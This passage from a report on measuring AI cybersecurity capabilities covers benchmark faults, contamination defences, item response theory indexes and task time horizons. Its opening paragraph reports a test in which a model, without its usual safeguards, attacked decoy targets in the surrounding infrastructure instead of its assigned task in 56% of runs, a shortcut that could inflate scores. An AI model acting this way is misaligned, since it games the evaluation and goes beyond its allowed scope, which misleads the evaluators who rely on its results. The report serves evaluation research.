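Shortcuts in this study depended far more on the benchmark than on the model, but models can differ sharply when the incentive to take a shortcut is stronger. OpenAI took the hardest ExploitGym tasks and added decoy targets in the surrounding infrastructure to test whether a model would attack those instead of doing its task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. If the infrastructure had held real flags, this behavior could have raised Sol's score without changing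 Astra's.

### Correct work that counts as a failure

When Lee and colleagues prepared NYU CTF Bench for their experiments, they found faults in 26 of its puzzles, including missing setup files, incomplete materials and inconsistent configurations. Every model fails a puzzle that lacks a necessary file, which makes the benchmark seem harder than it is. In some of the failed runs in their transcripts, the agent's session had stalled. This was more common with D-CIPHER than with EnIGMA, the other harness, so part of the difference between their results reflects technical reliability.

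Other failures come from the grader. SEC-bench Pro asks agents to find bugs in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. OpenAI found that its public grader was too inaccurate at identifying which source files caused a crash, which limited how high scores could go. OpenAI replaced this step with a second AI agent that reads the transcript and checks whether repairing the target files stops the crash, and reported the improvement to the benchmark's maintainer.

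depthfirst examined failures on CyberGym and found several that didn't clearly reflect a lack of skill. In some, the description of the bug didn't match the developers' fix. In others, the error report from the crash didn't match the expected one, or the harness had interfered. depthfirst gives no counts, but Ding and Wu's audit found the same kinds of mismatch.

These faults matter most near the top of the scale. In the formula above, the reported score approaches its maximum of 1 − f as s approaches 100%. Suppose CyberGym's grader rejects every correct answer on 60 of the 1,507 tasks, or 4%. A perfect agent would then score 96%. An agent that scored 90% would have failed about 150 tasks, but only about 90 of those would be real failures. One that scored 98% would have passed at least 30 of the faulty tasks, perhaps because its developers had tuned it to the grader's quirks. A rise from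 90% to 98% could therefore include both real progress and tuning, and readers can't separate the two from the totals alone.

Removing faulty tasks after testing can introduce bias. Evaluators naturally look hardest at the tasks their own model failed, and every one they discard raises that model's score. A fairer procedure is to have people who don't know the results decide which tasks are faulty, then rescore every model on the rest.

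### Defences and what they cost

Private tasks protect most directly against memorised answers. The reverse-engineering benchmark SRE-Bench uses 19 programs that its designers wrote and never published. On a single attempt, Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks and Sol solved 55.9%, so memorised solutions are unlikely to explain Astra's lead there.

Outsiders can't check a private benchmark for faulty tasks. The 262 SRE-Bench tasks are also variations on those 19 programs, so they provide less information than 262 unrelated tasks would. Evaluators who test a commercial model through its developer's servers reveal the tasks to that developer, so the tasks stay private only if the developer doesn't train on them.

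Fresh tasks avoid some of this secrecy. Lee and colleagues' software enters agents in a live contest under a single team account and forwards only the first correct flag for each puzzle, so the agents barely affect the human competition. It also hides each agent's solves from the other agents. The researchers recommend treating live contests as the main evidence and older benchmarks as secondary.

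A contest ends after a day or two, so the researchers couldn't repeat their runs often enough to calculate confidence intervals. Models that enter different contests also face different puzzles, which makes progress over time hard to measure. Even new test problems may become familiar to later models through training, as could happen with the 20 public bugs in OpenAI's rebuilt ExploitBench.

A canary string is a unique random marker that is very easy to add to a benchmark's files. AI developers can search for it to find those files and remove them from their training data. If a model can complete the string, its training data probably included the files. The method works only if developers do the filtering, and it misses write-ups by competitors who didn't include the string.

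Blocking internet access stops agents from looking up answers but not from remembering them. The version of ExploitGym that OpenAI used for Astra keeps the test environment offline and prevents agents from installing software during a run. An incident in 2026 showed that such environments also need strict isolation to protect outside systems.

Blocking search makes a test less realistic, because real attackers and defenders use the internet. Lee and colleagues point out that human competitors normally begin by searching for similar flaws and techniques, and they don't consider that cheating. On one puzzle, their search-enabled agent read a general guide to such attacks and then found the flag on its own. An evaluator who wants to measure this kind of work can leave search on, record every page the agent opens, and disqualify runs in which it opened a page containing the solution. Tencent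 did something similar on CyberGym and had to rerun 127 attempts.

All of these measures can fail without anyone noticing, so someone has to read transcripts. AI judges can screen them first, as they did in the August study. People then reviewed the 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning and a sample of the other verdicts. If reviewers check n randomly chosen passes and find nothing wrong, the true share of bad passes could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 50 transcripts, that limit is 6%, or roughly 75 of GLM-5.3's 1,286 CyberGym passes. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 transcripts with no bad passes among them.

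Reviewers should sample failures as well as passes. A missing file or an unreachable server can affect every model, and reviewers who read only the passes will miss it. Other setup errors, such as the misconfigured router in AISI's Zero Energy range, make a task easier than its designers intended, and reviewers should look for those in the passes.

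## Combining many benchmarks into one estimate

Even a benchmark with sound tasks and accurate grading separates models only over a limited range of ability. Nearly all the models that Lee and Brumley tested on ExploitBench failed to produce full exploits, while Cybench is now too easy to distinguish the best models from one another.

Evaluators also rarely run every model on every benchmark. For *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) gathered 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, hardly any of them about security. A complete table would have held 6,802 scores. A model from 2024 and one from 2026 may have no benchmark in common, or only one that is too hard for the older model or too easy for the newer one.

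Analysts deal with both problems by fitting one formula to all the available scores, which gives every model a place on the same scale.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Picture a table with a row for each model, a column for each task, and a 1 or 0 wherever someone has run that model on that task. Zhang and colleagues' first Cybench experiments fill a small one completely, with eight models and 40 tasks. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, explains such a table with an ability θ for each model, and a difficulty b and a slope a for each task:

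chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. The slope sets how quickly the chance of success rises as ability exceeds difficulty. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes whose predictions come closest to the real results.

The formula also works for whole benchmarks, where it predicts a model's score instead of its chance of solving one task. The slope then depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. Ho and colleagues used this version because task-by-task results aren't available for many benchmarks.

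In this invented example, both benchmarks have a slope of 1:

| | Easy benchmark (difficulty −1) | Hard benchmark (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (ability 3) | 98.2% | 26.9% |
| Model B (ability 5) | 99.8% | 73.1% |

If each benchmark had 40 tasks, both models would typically solve 39 or 40 of the easy ones, so nobody could tell the models apart from those results. On the hard benchmark, A would solve about 11 tasks and B about 29.

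The same arithmetic can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose an old model scored 50% on an old benchmark, and a new model scored 50% on a new one. A third model scored 88% on the old benchmark and 12% on the new one. If both slopes are 1, the third model's ability is 2 units above the old benchmark's difficulty and 2 units below the new one's. The new benchmark is therefore 4 units harder, and the new model is 4 units more able than the old one. That conclusion depends entirely on the third model's two scores, so real indexes need many models that were tested on more than one benchmark.

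The scale is arbitrary, since adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions. The research organisation Epoch AI, which publishes an index based on Ho and colleagues' method, sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

The method can't determine the difficulty of a task that every model fails, because any sufficiently high difficulty fits the results. The same is true of the ability of a model that passes every task. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) applied a task-level version of the method to Cybench and left out the tasks that no model had solved.

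### Epoch AI's cyber index

In June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Most measure how well a model builds exploits, and only one is explicitly about defence.

Epoch AI drew a straight trend line through the models' index values since early 2025. A model's lead in months is its height above that line divided by the line's monthly rise. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

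These figures are for the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received in April. An earlier version scored very close to GPT-5.5 on the index, which explains some of the public disagreement about whether Mythos Preview was better.

The interval of 3 to 13 months is fairly strong evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend, but weak evidence of how far ahead it was. Its lead could be anywhere from the central estimate for GPT-5.5 to more than a year.

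According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the current version of the index calculates such intervals by estimating each model's ability 2,000 times. Each estimate uses a random selection of that model's own benchmark results, with repeats allowed. A wide interval means that the estimate depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. The intervals don't account for errors that shift most of the benchmarks in the same direction.

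Mythos Preview's lead over GPT-5.5 is less certain than its lead over the trend. If the two models' errors are independent and roughly normally distributed, the gap of about 4 months is only 1.2 standard errors. Both models were scored on many of the same benchmarks, so some of the errors should cancel, but Epoch AI gives no interval for the difference. ExploitBench offers more direct evidence, because Mythos Preview built many full exploits on it and GPT-5.5 built almost none.

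Epoch AI also set a maximum achievable score for ExploitGym and for CyberGym. ExploitGym's creators privately estimated that 60–70% of its bugs allow an agent to run its own code with the standard defences off. Epoch AI therefore used 65% as the maximum, which rescales Mythos Preview's 17.5% to about 27%. It reports that any maximum of 50% or more gives similar results. For CyberGym it used 95%, because about 5% of the descriptions were too vague, but it suspects the real maximum is lower.

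### Scores converted into working time

A time horizon is easier to interpret than an index value such as 150, which means little by itself. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human takes, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, introduced the method for software work in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

To calculate a horizon, evaluators record how long each task takes a person and fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. With t for the human time, h for the horizon and β for the slope, the curve is:

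chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

This is the earlier formula with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. If h is 4 hours and β is 1, the model succeeds on half of 4-hour tasks, 80% of 1-hour tasks and 9% of 40-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is 4 hours but its 80% horizon is 1 hour, so horizons are comparable only at the same success rate.

Several groups have estimated how fast the horizon for security tasks is growing:

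| Estimate | Success rate | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | 50% | — | about 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | — | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | since 2024 | 5.7 months |

*Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025) put the best models' 50% horizon at 6 minutes in June 2025, using one attempt per task. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, later estimated about 3 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The tasks and human times differ, so the rise from 6 minutes to 3 hours isn't a clean measure of progress.

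To check whether its estimate of 4.7 months depended on any single model, AISI left out one model at a time and got doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than AISI's trend predicted, and AISI said it was unclear whether this was an isolated jump or the start of faster growth.

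Small differences in doubling time greatly change forecasts. Going from 1-hour tasks to 40-hour tasks requires 5.3 doublings, which take 25 months at AISI's February rate and 43 months at its November rate.

### Where the human times come from

The most direct way to measure how long tasks take people is to watch experts do them, but this is expensive, and AISI did it for only some of its tasks. Only six tasks in its suite take eight hours or more, and AISI has few measured times for those. Ten security professionals took part in Lyptus Research's study of 291 tasks.

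Competition records are an easier source of task times. In *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters used Cybench's first-solve times, which are set by the fastest team, as the main guide for estimating how long other puzzles would take. Peters later agreed that using these times could be a significant reason the resulting horizons were so much shorter than METR's. If a typical expert needs two hours for a puzzle that the winning team solved in 20 minutes, a model that solves it gets credit for only a 20-minute task.

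*Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) used a live contest in March 2025 that 8,129 human teams entered. Its human times came from the top 1% of teams. This is less extreme than using only the fastest team, but those teams are still far from typical professionals.

Liu and colleagues estimated each task's difficulty from the models' results, then used 170 tasks with known human times to convert difficulty into minutes, so they didn't need to time people on new benchmarks. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time, and the fitted line explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of those times. The 50% horizon doubled about every 6 months, close to METR's original estimate of 7 months. But they fitted the conversion to software and AI research tasks, so its predictions for security puzzles depend on the same relationship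 holding there.

Errors in human task times don't always affect the trend. If every time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, but the doubling time stays the same. If experts overestimate only the long tasks, the newest models get inflated horizons and progress looks faster than it is.

The token budget can affect the estimate as much as the human times. In Lyptus Research's study, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens to 10.5 hours with 10 million. At the study's recent doubling time, the same increase would take about ten months of progress.

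### Objections to a single number

Companies choose which results to publish, and an index built from flattering results will overstate capability. Epoch AI acknowledges this but says it also runs its own evaluations and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results. This defends its general index better than its cyber index, which relies on developers' reports for several benchmarks, though it also includes independent results from AISI and from academic benchmarks.

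The source of a score can also affect its weight. Epoch AI now counts 34 cyber benchmarks in the index. Its June list has fifteen entries, which also come to 34 if each AISI puzzle tier, each cyber range and both versions of OpenAI's puzzle test are counted separately. On that count, OpenAI's 15 private ranges make up almost half the total, and only OpenAI reports results on them. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones roughly doubles its weight, and they see task-by-task results as the remedy.

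The fit also gives a score from 40 tasks the same weight as one from 1,507, although the first is much less certain.

Test conditions also differ. The index mixes single-attempt scores with OpenAI's pass@12 and pass@16 results. This matters less if every model on a benchmark gets the same number of attempts, because the formula then treats that benchmark as easier. Differences in harness or budget between models on the same benchmark are more serious, because the formula counts a better setup as greater ability.

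SCONE-bench, Anthropic's smart-contract test, may be another such case. Epoch AI took most models' success rates from a chart and Mythos Preview's 100% from a remark that it had exploited every vulnerability tested. The full benchmark has 405 contracts, but the perfect result that Cheng and colleagues report for Mythos Preview covers only 12. If the remark refers to those 12, the index compares scores from different sets of contracts.

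A single number also hides differences between skills. In *Beyond Success Rate*, for example, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 rank differently on attack and defence. AISI compared GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, with earlier closed models and found it about 4 months behind on short tasks and nearly 7 months behind on The Last Ones, a cyber range. AISI considers the range result weaker evidence.

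Ho and colleagues agree that ability isn't a single quantity, but say that treating it as one predicts scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, their formula explained an average of 81% of the variation. It also made systematic errors, underestimating Claude models on a programming benchmark and overestimating them on one that involves images.

Epoch AI limits its conclusion to building exploits, because it found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. It looked at public vulnerability records instead. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview's release. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for finding flaws, so the increase could come from more searching and not from a more capable model.

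Much of Mythos Preview's lead on the index comes from four sources, ExploitGym, ExploitBench, AISI's ranges and SCONE-bench. Epoch AI replies that older benchmarks were too close to saturation to show the gap, so a lead could appear only on harder ones. The method should work this way, as in the example with models A and B. But a new benchmark's difficulty is hard to estimate when few models have done well on it. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty in such cases, which could also inflate the estimated ability of a model that does well on the benchmark.

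They also tested whether their method could detect a sudden acceleration in progress. In simulated data with no acceleration, it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate and combining it with other evidence.
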